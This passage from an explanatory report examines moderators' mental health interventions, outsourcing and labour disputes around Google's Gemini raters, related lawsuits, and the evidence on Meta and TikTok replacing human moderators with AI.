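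Tests with more realistic conditions gave mixed results. Lewitzka and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which working moderators saw ordinary images for two weeks, then greyscale or blurred ones for the next two. Positive feelings rose among the 76 who switched to greyscale and fell among the 37 who switched to blurred images, which they found frustrating. Negative feelings did not change in either group. The study had no comparison group that kept seeing ordinary images, so the moderators' expectations or an easier two weeks could explain the improvement.

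In another experiment, mock moderators who could adjust the blur on each image with a slider felt more positive than people who saw everything unblurred. Being able to control the blur may matter more than the blur itself.

### Imaginary glass and baby animals

Guides for journalists who handle violent footage recommend imagining a sheet of bulletproof glass in front of the screen, so that the material feels further away. In *No evidence of protection*, McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues (2026) tested this with 202 online workers in a similar simulation. About half of them imagined the glass and received three reminders to keep doing so. They averaged 9.4 intrusive memories, compared with 9.9 for the others, and their mood and anxiety were no better. The researchers conclude that nobody should recommend the technique to moderators. It probably has little effect on accuracy, because it doesn't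 hide any of the material, but it gives moderators one more thing to remember when they have only seconds to make each decision.

McDonough and colleagues also describe an experiment by Cook and colleagues (2022), in which experienced moderators became more stressed after seeing pleasant images, such as baby animals, during breaks in a simulated moderation task. Cook and colleagues suggested that the images had triggered compassion fatigue, in which people worn down by others' suffering find it harder to respond with care. The result is a reason to avoid filling breaks with more images, but not a reason to remove the breaks.

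Lewitzka's two experiments with altered images and McDonough's with imaginary glass each tested participants in a single session. They are good evidence that these methods do little to reduce the immediate shock, but they cannot rule out a benefit that builds up over months.

### Resilience training

TaskUs, an outsourcing company, tested a training programme on its own moderators as they did their jobs. During paid hours, licensed professionals and coaches taught them skills such as calming the body after a shock. Between 80 and 90 percent of the moderators attended. TaskUs's own researchers ran the study, *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, which had no control group.

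The surveys spanned 18 months, but the researchers followed each person for a shorter time. The average moderator took the first survey about two months after joining and the last one about 11 months later. Of the 311 moderators at the start, 131 completed all three surveys:

| Average score | Possible range | After 2 months | After 8 months | After 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary traumatic stress | 10–50 | 20.2 | 20.4 | 21.2 |
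| Burnout | 10–50 | 16.9 | 17.7 | 18.0 |
| Satisfaction from helping others | 10–50 | 45.2 | 44.6 | 43.6 |
| Resilience | 0–40 | 35.7 | 35.1 | 34.9 |

The increase in traumatic stress could be due to chance. The other three measures got slightly but significantly worse between the first and last surveys, including resilience, which the programme was meant to build.

TaskUs's researchers think the training probably helped keep traumatic stress stable. But it might have been just as stable without training, and the starting score already included any harm from the first two months. The results may also look better because 180 moderators did not complete the last survey. The published averages imply that this group started with an average traumatic stress score of about 21.8, compared with 20.2 for those who completed it. Some had not worked there long enough to take the survey, but others may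 have left because they were struggling.

The researchers argue that withholding training from a control group would be unethical, and suggest comparing different programmes instead. An employer could also train teams at different times and use those still waiting as a temporary comparison group. The study did not measure whether training changed the accuracy of moderators' decisions.

### Seeing less of the worst material

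OSHwiki recommends capping the hours that reviewers spend on disturbing material, alternating it with neutral work, and letting reviewers skip some items without penalty. It does not cite a trial of any of these measures. The evidence for them comes mainly from the surveys in which moderators who saw distressing material daily were worse off than those who saw it less often.

An employer can't determine from those surveys how to set the limit. Suppose ten moderators share 20 hours of graphic videos a day. They could each watch two hours every day, or four could watch five hours each while the others do something else, rotating so that everyone watches on two days of a five-day week. Total exposure is the same, but the second schedule is better if harm depends mostly on the number of days people are exposed, and worse if it comes from long sessions. Researchers could compare the two schedules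 without denying anyone protection.

Rotation could also raise or lower accuracy. Moderators who change queues have to know more rules and get less practice with each, but they may be less tired. OSHwiki warns that reviewers may get around safeguards to earn more, so a limit is unlikely to work if it cuts their pay.

Software can remove some of the worst material before anyone sees it, most reliably by matching copies of known files. This reduces how often people view such material overall, but each moderator may not see less of it, because software also handles much of the harmless material they would otherwise review.

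Filtering software can reduce the total number of graphic posts people see while increasing the number each moderator sees. Suppose a queue contains 10,000 posts, 500 of them graphic. A moderator who reviews 500 posts a day sees about 25 graphic ones. If software settles 80 percent of the graphic posts and 95 percent of the others, 100 graphic posts and 475 others remain. Fewer moderators are then needed, but each one who still reviews 500 posts a day sees about 87 graphic ones, more than three times as many as before. To protect them, the employer would have to lower the quota or share the work among more people. Filtering new material would also leave some mistakes uncorrected, because nobody would check the posts the software settled.

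### Which company is responsible?

Google's Gemini raters illustrate how outsourcing divides responsibility. Google decides what it wants rated and pays GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, to get it done. GlobalLogic employs some raters directly and hires others through at least seven staffing firms, according to *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reported that subcontracted raters took home about two thirds of their colleagues' wages after the staffing firms took their cut.

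Each company can say that another is responsible for reviewers' working conditions. Google told reporters that the raters "are employees of Hitachi, not Alphabet" (Google's parent company), and that Hitachi is responsible for their working conditions. Google also says it chooses suppliers carefully, expects them to treat workers fairly and audits whether they follow its code of conduct. But a contractor competing for Google's business has limited room to offer longer time limits or better pay. One subcontracted rater recalled a manager warning a team to speed up or lose their jobs, because the company had not yet secured the project.

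American labour law can treat two companies as joint employers if both have enough control over the workers. Both must then negotiate with the workers' union. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces this law, has found Google to be a joint employer of some of its other contract staff. A court nullified one such decision in April 2025, Fraizer reported. In April 2026, according to the Alphabet Workers Union (2026), the board found that Google had unlawfully refused to bargain over staff employed by Accenture, another contractor. That decision does not cover the GlobalLogic raters, and a duty to bargain does not by itself make a company liable for psychological harm.

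In the EU, employers have a general duty to protect workers' health, which includes mental health, according to OSHwiki. An outsourced moderator's employer is normally the contractor. Self-employed reviewers generally fall outside these rules and are responsible for their own safety, even if the client has introduced protections. According to OSHwiki, the EU's due diligence directive is expected to apply to large companies that use reviewers. It would require them to look for serious harm among their business partners as well as their own staff.

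### Pay, targets and warnings

Workers told the Guardian that pay at GlobalLogic started at $16 an hour for generalist raters and $21 for "super raters". Many super raters had advanced degrees. These wages are well above what data workers earn in Africa and South America, but some raters were on temporary terms without paid holidays.

AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers at 28 contractors, including people who rate search results. Their median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and 30 percent of respondents said they were paid for such time. For someone with the median wage and 29 paid hours, three unpaid hours a week reduce effective pay to $13.59 an hour, and eight reduce it to $11.76. The researchers recruited people through social media and worker networks, so those with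 complaints may have been more likely to take part.

Time limits can reduce raters' pay as well as their accuracy. A worker at Telus, another contractor, described having five minutes to check a video that might last three hours, with no pay for any extra time. A GlobalLogic rater said she and her colleagues had to be 97 percent accurate, although their instructions did not cover many of the answers they rated. Andrew Lauzon, a super rater, said managers told raters who didn't know something to ask Gemini instead of researching it themselves. This is faster, but raters then rely partly on Gemini to check Gemini's answers.

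Secrecy agreements restrict what workers can say about their work. One rater complained that she could not describe her job in enough detail on her CV. The agreements also make it harder for outsiders to verify workers' accounts, and may discourage people from asking for help.

Some raters also get little warning about the material. Rachael Sawyer told The Guardian that neither the job title nor the description mentioned moderation, and that nobody asked her to sign a consent form when she started. Fraizer reported that Sawyer later received a waiver acknowledging that the work could harm her mental health. She refused to sign it, and her conditions stayed the same. She described anxiety and panic attacks, and said her employer offered no mental health support.

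In the survey, 70 percent of workers said their employers had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Most could opt out or move to another project, but 11 percent said they would lose their jobs if they refused. One worker feared that opting out would leave no tasks to do. When refusing could mean losing work, a signed form is weak evidence that someone freely accepted the risk.

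TaskUs says it discusses the nature of the work with candidates before hiring them and uses a psychological test to predict who will cope. A clear warning lets people turn the job down, but it doesn't make the material less harmful for those who accept. Screening doesn't either, and it could exclude people who would have coped well.

### The dispute at GlobalLogic

In January 2025, Ricardo Levario, one of GlobalLogic's first super raters, and other union members used the company's internal social channels to send colleagues a survey about pay and working conditions. Two weeks later, GlobalLogic restricted those channels. At a staff meeting, a manager encouraged raters to keep chatting about films and pets but said it was not appropriate to discuss money and benefits with everyone. Levario complained to Hitachi. GlobalLogic's head of human resources replied at 8:59 on a Monday morning, and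 Levario lost his job by 1 p.m. that day.

*Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (Eidelson, 2025) reported that the union then filed a complaint with the NLRB. The union accused GlobalLogic of banning talk about wages while allowing topics unrelated to work, and of firing Levario for bringing up wages. American law protects employees who discuss their working conditions, even if they have no recognised union. GlobalLogic told Levario that he had violated the new policy, and declined to comment to The Guardian and Fraizer.

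GlobalLogic later fired Michael Bailey, who had shared a recording of his disciplinary meeting in a private union chat, and another worker who had warned colleagues that taking on management duties might affect their right to join the union. Fraizer reported that union membership tripled after Levario's dismissal.

More than 200 contractors lost their jobs in the summer of 2025, according to HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'* (2025). Workers alleged that the dismissals were part of an effort to silence protests over pay and conditions. Outlook Business, citing an investigation by Wired, reported that they followed demands for better pay and attempts to unionise. The timing is suspicious but does not prove retaliation, because GlobalLogic had been cutting staff since the start of the year. To settle the question, investigators would need to know how the company chose whom to dismiss and whether union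 members were more likely to be dismissed.

The complaints were unresolved when last listed. The original case, NLRB's *GlobalLogic and Hitachi, Joint Employers* (2025), was open in December 2025. NLRB's *GlobalLogic and Digitive as Joint Employer/GlobalLogic and Hitachi as Joint Employer* (2025), which also names one of the staffing firms, was open in November 2025. A complaint filed in May 2025 about a dismissal was still open in April 2026, according to the NLRB. None of the three case titles names Google.

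If the raters win, the board can order their employer to change a policy or to reinstate workers with back pay, but it cannot impose punitive damages.

### What the lawsuits settled

In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by moderators in the United States who said that the work had given them PTSD and other conditions. About 11,250 current and former moderators were eligible, an average of roughly $4,600 each before legal fees, though people with a diagnosis could claim more. Facebook also promised counselling and tools that would mute sound and show videos in black and white by default. The settlement showed that moderators who worked for contractors could obtain money and changes from the platform itself. But because the case never went to trial, no court decided whether Facebook had caused their illnesses or had a legal duty to prevent them. The agreement also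 didn't require evidence that the tools worked, and later experiments suggest that showing images in grey may not help much.

The lawsuit by 185 former moderators, whose diagnoses formed part of their evidence, is one of several claims against Meta and its contractors in Kenya. Another former moderator, Daniel Motaung, sued in 2022 over his working conditions and his dismissal after trying to organise a union. In September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that moderators could sue Meta there, although it is a foreign company and says it did not employ them. The court did not decide whether Meta was their employer, whether the work caused their illnesses or how much anyone should pay. In May 2025, Fraizer described the litigation over the Kenyan workers as ongoing.

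In January 2024, a labour court in Barcelona, Spain, ruled that a moderator's mental illness came from his work reviewing Facebook and Instagram content for a contractor. The case concerned how to classify his sick leave, which can affect a worker's benefits. The ruling supports the claim that a moderator can suffer a workplace injury without a physical accident. It did not make Meta liable for compensation, and other moderators would still have to prove what caused their own illnesses. According to OSHwiki, current EU rules do not ensure that self-employed reviewers can get psychological harm recognised as work-related.

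### What reviewers ask for

In April 2025, moderators' unions from nine countries formed a global alliance. The alliance and UNI Global Union, an international federation, published eight demands: limits on exposure, realistic quotas, trauma training, accessible counselling, secure jobs with a living wage, joint health and safety committees, better protection for migrant workers, and the right to organise.

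These demands concern working conditions that reviewers cannot change by imagining a pane of glass. Counselling would be more useful if reviewers could trust it. Some African moderators said that counsellors reported their conversations to managers. OSHwiki recommends keeping counselling separate from performance reviews and continuing support after someone leaves. Migrant workers need particular protection if losing their job could also mean losing the right to stay in the country.

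The GlobalLogic raters asked for better pay parity and job security. The union and TechEquity also want technology companies to share legal liability with their contractors and join negotiations. Workers in their survey most often asked for paid time to look after their wellbeing, which 63 percent wanted and 11 percent already had. Sixty-two percent said their employer provided no mental health support, and only 1 percent had a time limit on sensitive work. One technical writer proposed moving people off such work after six months to a year, without cutting their pay.

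Some companies provide part of what reviewers want. TaskUs pays moderators for time spent in its wellbeing programme, and Meta offers image controls. However, Lewitzka and colleagues cite a survey in which moderators' access to such controls varied. The union and TechEquity say no major technology company has adopted the full set of standards that labour and advocacy groups recommend.

Organised workers have won some improvements. In 2023, raters for Google's search engine, some of whom earned as little as $10 an hour, got a raise to $14. A 2024 contract for Accenture staff working on Google Help guaranteed remote work, 30 days' notice of layoffs and six weeks of severance pay, and banned software that tracks keystrokes and mouse movements. GlobalLogic's raters could seek similar terms, but even if they won them, Google could cancel its contract with the company.

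## Can AI replace most human moderators?

Software already makes most moderation decisions. Meta and TikTok now use it for many decisions that people used to make, and both say their moderation has improved as a result. Some of their published figures support this, but neither company has released a test that outsiders could check.

### What Meta is changing

In *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, Meta (2026) announced on March 19 that it would move to more advanced AI over the next few years and rely less on the outside companies that supply many of its moderators. It promised to adopt each new system only after it had consistently outperformed existing methods. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on final appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. Meta expects AI to take over repetitive reviews of graphic content and moderation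 in areas where offenders keep changing their tactics, such as scams and drug sales.

By June, LLMs had taken over about half of all requests for human review at Meta, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times investigation. Meta wanted them to handle nine in ten requests for certain types of content by the end of 2026. The newspaper's sources said the switch would save billions of dollars and was mainly meant to help pay for Meta's investments in AI. Meta denied this and said the purpose was to improve moderation.

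The 90 percent target for certain content types is easy to misread. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) applies it to staff in the headline and to almost all of Meta's review work in the text. Suppose that those content types account for 40 percent of review requests, and that LLMs handle 90 percent of those requests and 50 percent of the rest. LLMs would then handle 66 percent of all requests. The number of moderators would presumably fall by less than 66 percent, because the cases left to people tend to take longer.

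### The case for replacement

The best reason to replace moderators is that the work can harm them. If software handles a video of a murder, no moderator has to watch it. Even the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposes replacing moderators, calls this the main benefit of automation. It adds that the people who train the models face similar material. But a model can apply what it learned from one labelled video to many others, so training should expose fewer people than reviewing every video by hand.

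AI can also cover more languages. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages. With AI, Meta can add capacity in any of these languages when needed. If riots break out in a country where it has 20 moderators, it cannot hire and train 200 more by the next morning, but it can run more copies of a model.

A model can also be more consistent. Two of Meta's moderators reached opposite decisions on the Pakistani politician's speech about hanging generals. An LLM with the same instructions will usually treat identical posts alike.

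Speed matters because a post does most of its harm while people can see it. A fast system can also combine more information than a hurried moderator. In one of Meta's examples, someone logged in to an account from a new location, changed the password and edited the profile. Each step looked harmless by itself, but the AI identified the combination as a takeover.

In Meta's early tests, one AI system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did, with a mistake rate more than 60 percent lower. Another found 5,000 attempts a day to steal people's login details that no review team had caught. In the same tests, user reports about impersonation of the most frequently targeted celebrities fell by more than 80 percent, and views of advertisements with scams or other serious violations fell by 7 percent. By June, Meta also reported that, on average across its tests, LLMs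 made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people and found 10 percent more violations.

In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, similarly write that if the systems work as Meta hopes, they could reduce wrongful removals, explain decisions better and improve moderation in languages with little training data.

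### What the test results leave out

The average improvement is much smaller than the result for sexual solicitation. Suppose human moderators review a batch of posts containing 1,500 violations, catch 1,000 of them and remove 100 acceptable posts. If "mistakes" means wrongful removals, an LLM that matched Meta's averages would catch 1,100 violations and remove 87 acceptable posts. Precision would rise from 91 to 93 percent and recall from 67 to 73 percent.

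An average can also hide policies on which the LLM does worse than people. If it made 40 percent fewer mistakes on half of the work and 14 percent more on the other half, the average would still be 13 percent fewer. Meta's promise to wait until a system does better than people in all of Meta's tests would prevent this only if the company tests each policy and language separately.

Meta gives no sample size for these results and does not name the languages it tested. The 98 percent figure describes where the systems can operate, not how accurate they are there. A test mostly in English could produce a good average even if the model often misclassified Amharic content.

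It is also unclear who decided which answers were correct in these tests. Meta says it compares a system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deployment. That is a sensible standard, but it cannot reveal mistakes the model learned from people, and Meta trained its LLMs on past human decisions, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*.

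The results also don't show how well people could do under better conditions. The people in Meta's comparison may have been contractors with only seconds per post. In the test by Levi and colleagues, specialists answering a few narrow questions beat six older models. Meta has not said whether its moderators would beat the new LLMs if they had more time or could use the LLMs' evidence.

The model may also have changed. Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation, but by June it had told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. In November it again cited 13 percent and 10 percent as its latest results. Meta did not say which model the figures were for, and results for Gemini would not necessarily hold for Muse Spark.

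Finally, counting mistakes treats them as equally serious. Wrongly deleting a joke counts the same as wrongly deleting a video that might be the only evidence of a war crime. Severe errors may be too rare for an ordinary test to find. If one decision in 10,000 is a severe error, a test of 1,000 decisions has less than a 10 percent chance of including one. Meta would need to test about 30,000 decisions to have a 95 percent chance of including one. Aswad and colleagues have urged Meta to publish its test results, including how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones.

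### What Meta's employees and EFF say

Some Meta employees say the change is going badly. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, summarises what they told The Guardian in November. They said AI systems often missed nuance, particularly outside English, and took down acceptable posts. "Skeleton teams" had to deal with the consequences, and users found it harder to get a mistake corrected. One employee called it "a mess" and described trying to contact teams that no longer existed. In June, the Financial Times's sources had also complained that the models removed or hid harmless posts, and that Meta was moving too fast without enough ways to measure the models' performance.

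Meta rejected the criticism in both cases. It told The Guardian that everyone was subject to the same rules, cited its test results and pointed out that users could appeal.

Both sides could be right about the number of mistakes. Meta counted 36.5 million false positives on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025, and a 13 percent reduction would still leave almost 32 million. Employees would see many wrongful removals either way and would not notice the ones the AI had prevented. Meta's worldwide precision held up in mid-2026, which is evidence against a general surge in wrongful removals, though not against a surge in one language. Users can appeal, but that does not resolve the complaint that too few people remain to fix mistakes.

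Meta has already overestimated AI once this year. It explored replacing much of its employees' work with AI agents, then dropped the most aggressive part of the plan when the technology did not work as well as expected, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*. The plan covered the whole company, so it is weak evidence about moderation in particular, but it is a reason to doubt Meta's timetable.

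The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) objects in principle to replacing human moderators with AI. In July 2026 it called moderation failures "a predictable consequence of deploying automated systems to make complex judgments" about language, culture and context. It recommends that software flag and rank posts while human moderators interpret context, handle sensitive cases and decide all appeals. It also wants companies to audit their systems for bias, especially in conflict zones and in languages with little training data.

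According to documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, Meta's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77 percent of the time. This presumably means that 77 percent of the deletions were wrong, not that most peaceful Arabic posts were deleted. That is a terrible result, but the classifiers predate current LLMs, which are supposed to be better at this task.

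EFF also quotes the scholar Rachel Griffin, who wrote that perfectly accurate moderation is "intrinsically impossible". That is true of both people and software, so it is not a reason to prefer either. The point about appeals is harder for Meta to answer, because users need some way to correct the mistakes that remain.

### TikTok after the cuts

TikTok has already made large cuts. These are the numbers of moderators it reported for the EU, from Euronews, Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok’s latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth* and Social Media Today:

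| Period | Moderators |
|---|---|
| October to December 2023 | 6,287 |
| First half of 2024 | 6,354 |
| December 2024 | 5,807 |
| Second half of 2025 | 3,674 |
| First half of 2026 | 3,738 |

The total fell by 41 percent from its peak, mostly during 2025, although TikTok may have changed how it counts.

AI did not take over all of this work. In August 2025, TikTok put more than 400 jobs at risk in London, where it had already planned cuts the year before. The Independent reported that the roles would go to other European offices and outside companies. Meta, by contrast, is cutting outside companies and promising to strengthen its own specialist teams.

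TikTok told a committee of British MPs that the evidence suggested its changes would make moderation faster and more effective. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, replied that TikTok had "come up empty" because it had shared neither its data nor its risk assessment, according to Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs’ concerns over AI moderation* (2025). TikTok called this inaccurate and said that, of the violating content it removed, it had found more than 99 percent before anyone reported it and removed more than 90 percent before anyone saw it.

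In April 2026, TikTok (2026) sent the committee a comparison of misinformation removals worldwide:

| | Late 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation videos removed | 1.30 million | 2.80 million |
| Removed before any report | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| Removed within 24 hours | 87.8% | 93.7% |
| Removed before any views | 80.1% | 93.0% |

These figures imply that the number of misinformation videos TikTok removed only after someone had seen them fell from about 258,000 to 196,000, even though total misinformation removals more than doubled. This is the best published evidence that moderation did not get worse. But the table leaves out the misinformation videos that TikTok missed. Over the same year, removals for all reasons fell from 0.7 to 0.5 percent of published videos, which could mean that users broke fewer rules or that TikTok missed more violations. TikTok confirmed some of the London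 redundancies only in December 2025, so these figures barely reflect them.

Outside researchers cannot easily measure the effect of TikTok's moderator cuts. *TikTok, child safety, and the Digital Services Act* (Mutu and Pătraș, 2026) analysed 11.6 million of TikTok's entries in the EU database from four dates in 2024 and 2025. Those entries describe actions that TikTok took, so they cannot show what it left online. TikTok could have measured the effect by having the same people label random samples of views from before and after the cuts, in languages that lost many moderators and in languages that lost few.

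Dismissed moderators say that people catch what software misses. Lynda Ouazar, who worked at TikTok in London for three years, told Elton (2026), in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, that the material software missed included terrorism, child sexual exploitation and self-harm. TikTok says that automated systems made more than 97 percent of its 188 million removals in the second quarter of 2026. That leaves up to 5.6 million removals, or about 62,000 a day, not counting videos that moderators checked and left up.

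### One mistake in thousands of posts

A single model can repeat the same mistake on every similar post. Suppose that 10,000 posts contain a slang phrase that sounds like a threat but isn't, and that each moderator who sees one has a 10 percent chance of misreading it. Moderators will wrongly remove about 1,000 posts. Suppose an LLM also has a 10 percent chance of misreading the phrase, but treats every post that contains it alike. It will probably remove none of them, but it has a 10 percent chance of removing all 10,000. Both average 1,000 wrongful removals, but the LLM's worst case is ten times that.

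Appeals make the difference larger. If a second moderator reviews each wrongful removal, about 90 percent of the posts will go back up, but none will if the same LLM decides the appeals in the same way. Meta has not promised that a person will decide appeals over removed posts.

Some evidence supports this mechanism. In late 2025, one bug briefly more than doubled Meta's false positives. A second model may not catch the first one's mistakes, since all six models tested by Levi and colleagues wrongly classified the same video about caffeine as drug content. EMARKETER's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation processes with AI* warns advertisers that AI can make mistakes much faster than people and in greater volume, but does not measure the harm.

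However, a repeated mistake is easier to correct once someone notices it. Engineers can change the instructions and restore all 10,000 posts, which is much quicker than retraining thousands of moderators. The harm from a repeated mistake therefore depends largely on how quickly the company finds it. Moderators can share a mistake too, as in the Taliban case.

### Fewer human decisions to learn from

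Meta used moderators' past decisions, including decisions on appeals, to train the LLMs that are replacing them. If people make fewer decisions, Meta will have fewer new examples of slang, scams and changing political language. The remaining decisions will also be unrepresentative, because people will mostly see appeals and unusual cases.

The loss could be greatest in small languages. Suppose that moderators review 5,000 posts a month in one such language. If Meta cut human review by 90 percent in every language, 500 would remain, or 50 for each of ten policies. With 50 posts, Meta could estimate precision to within about nine percentage points at best. EFF cites research by the Center for Democracy and Technology that found errors and inconsistencies in labelled data for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili, partly because companies had hired so few people who spoke them.

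TikTok may have lost some of its human checks as well. Ouazar and three colleagues are suing the company. Their main job was to train outsourced moderators and review their decisions, according to *UK TikTok hit with second union-busting lawsuit in two months* by Foxglove, a campaign group that supports the lawsuit. Foxglove alleges that TikTok dismissed the last 11 members of their team for belonging to a union. TikTok had created a new team of "AI Data Operations Specialists", whose job description Foxglove calls almost identical to the old team's. If so, different people may have continued much of the checking.

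These cases show that the models depend on human decisions, but not that a lack of those decisions has made the models less accurate. A company can also avoid the problem fairly cheaply by paying people to label a random sample of posts in every language, including posts the model was sure about. Aswad and colleagues want Meta to audit its models regularly and use people's corrections to retrain them.

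### The cases left to people

If AI handles the easy cases, the cases left for human moderators are harder on average. Suppose that 90 percent of a moderator's posts are easy, and that the moderator spends 15 seconds on each and judges 98 percent of them correctly. The other 10 percent take 90 seconds each, and the moderator judges 80 percent of them correctly. Overall, the moderator reviews 160 posts an hour and is right about 96 percent of the time. Once an LLM handles all the easy posts, the same moderator can review only 40 an hour and is right 80 percent of the time.

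In the broader test by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, the questions left to people were those where the AI was least confident, and people got most of them wrong without help.

It is less clear that the remaining work becomes more disturbing. TikTok claims that AI tools cut moderators' exposure to graphic content by 76 percent in a year, according to TechRepublic's *Sacked TikTok UK Staff Launch Legal Action Over Union Vote Timing*. Even if that figure describes total exposure and the workforce shrank by 37 percent, as it did in the EU during 2025, exposure per moderator fell by about 62 percent. TikTok has not explained how it measured exposure, but if the figure is roughly right, its remaining moderators see much less of this content than before.

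Meta wants AI to do repetitive reviews of graphic content, but people will still handle reports to the police, many of which presumably involve child abuse or threats to someone's life. A small team that does little else could see serious material every day, even if moderators at Meta see much less of it overall.

Employers would also have to change their accuracy targets. On the old mix of posts, the moderator in the example would have met the 90 percent standard that Gebrekidan reported at TikTok, but would fail it on the hard posts alone despite being no worse at the job.
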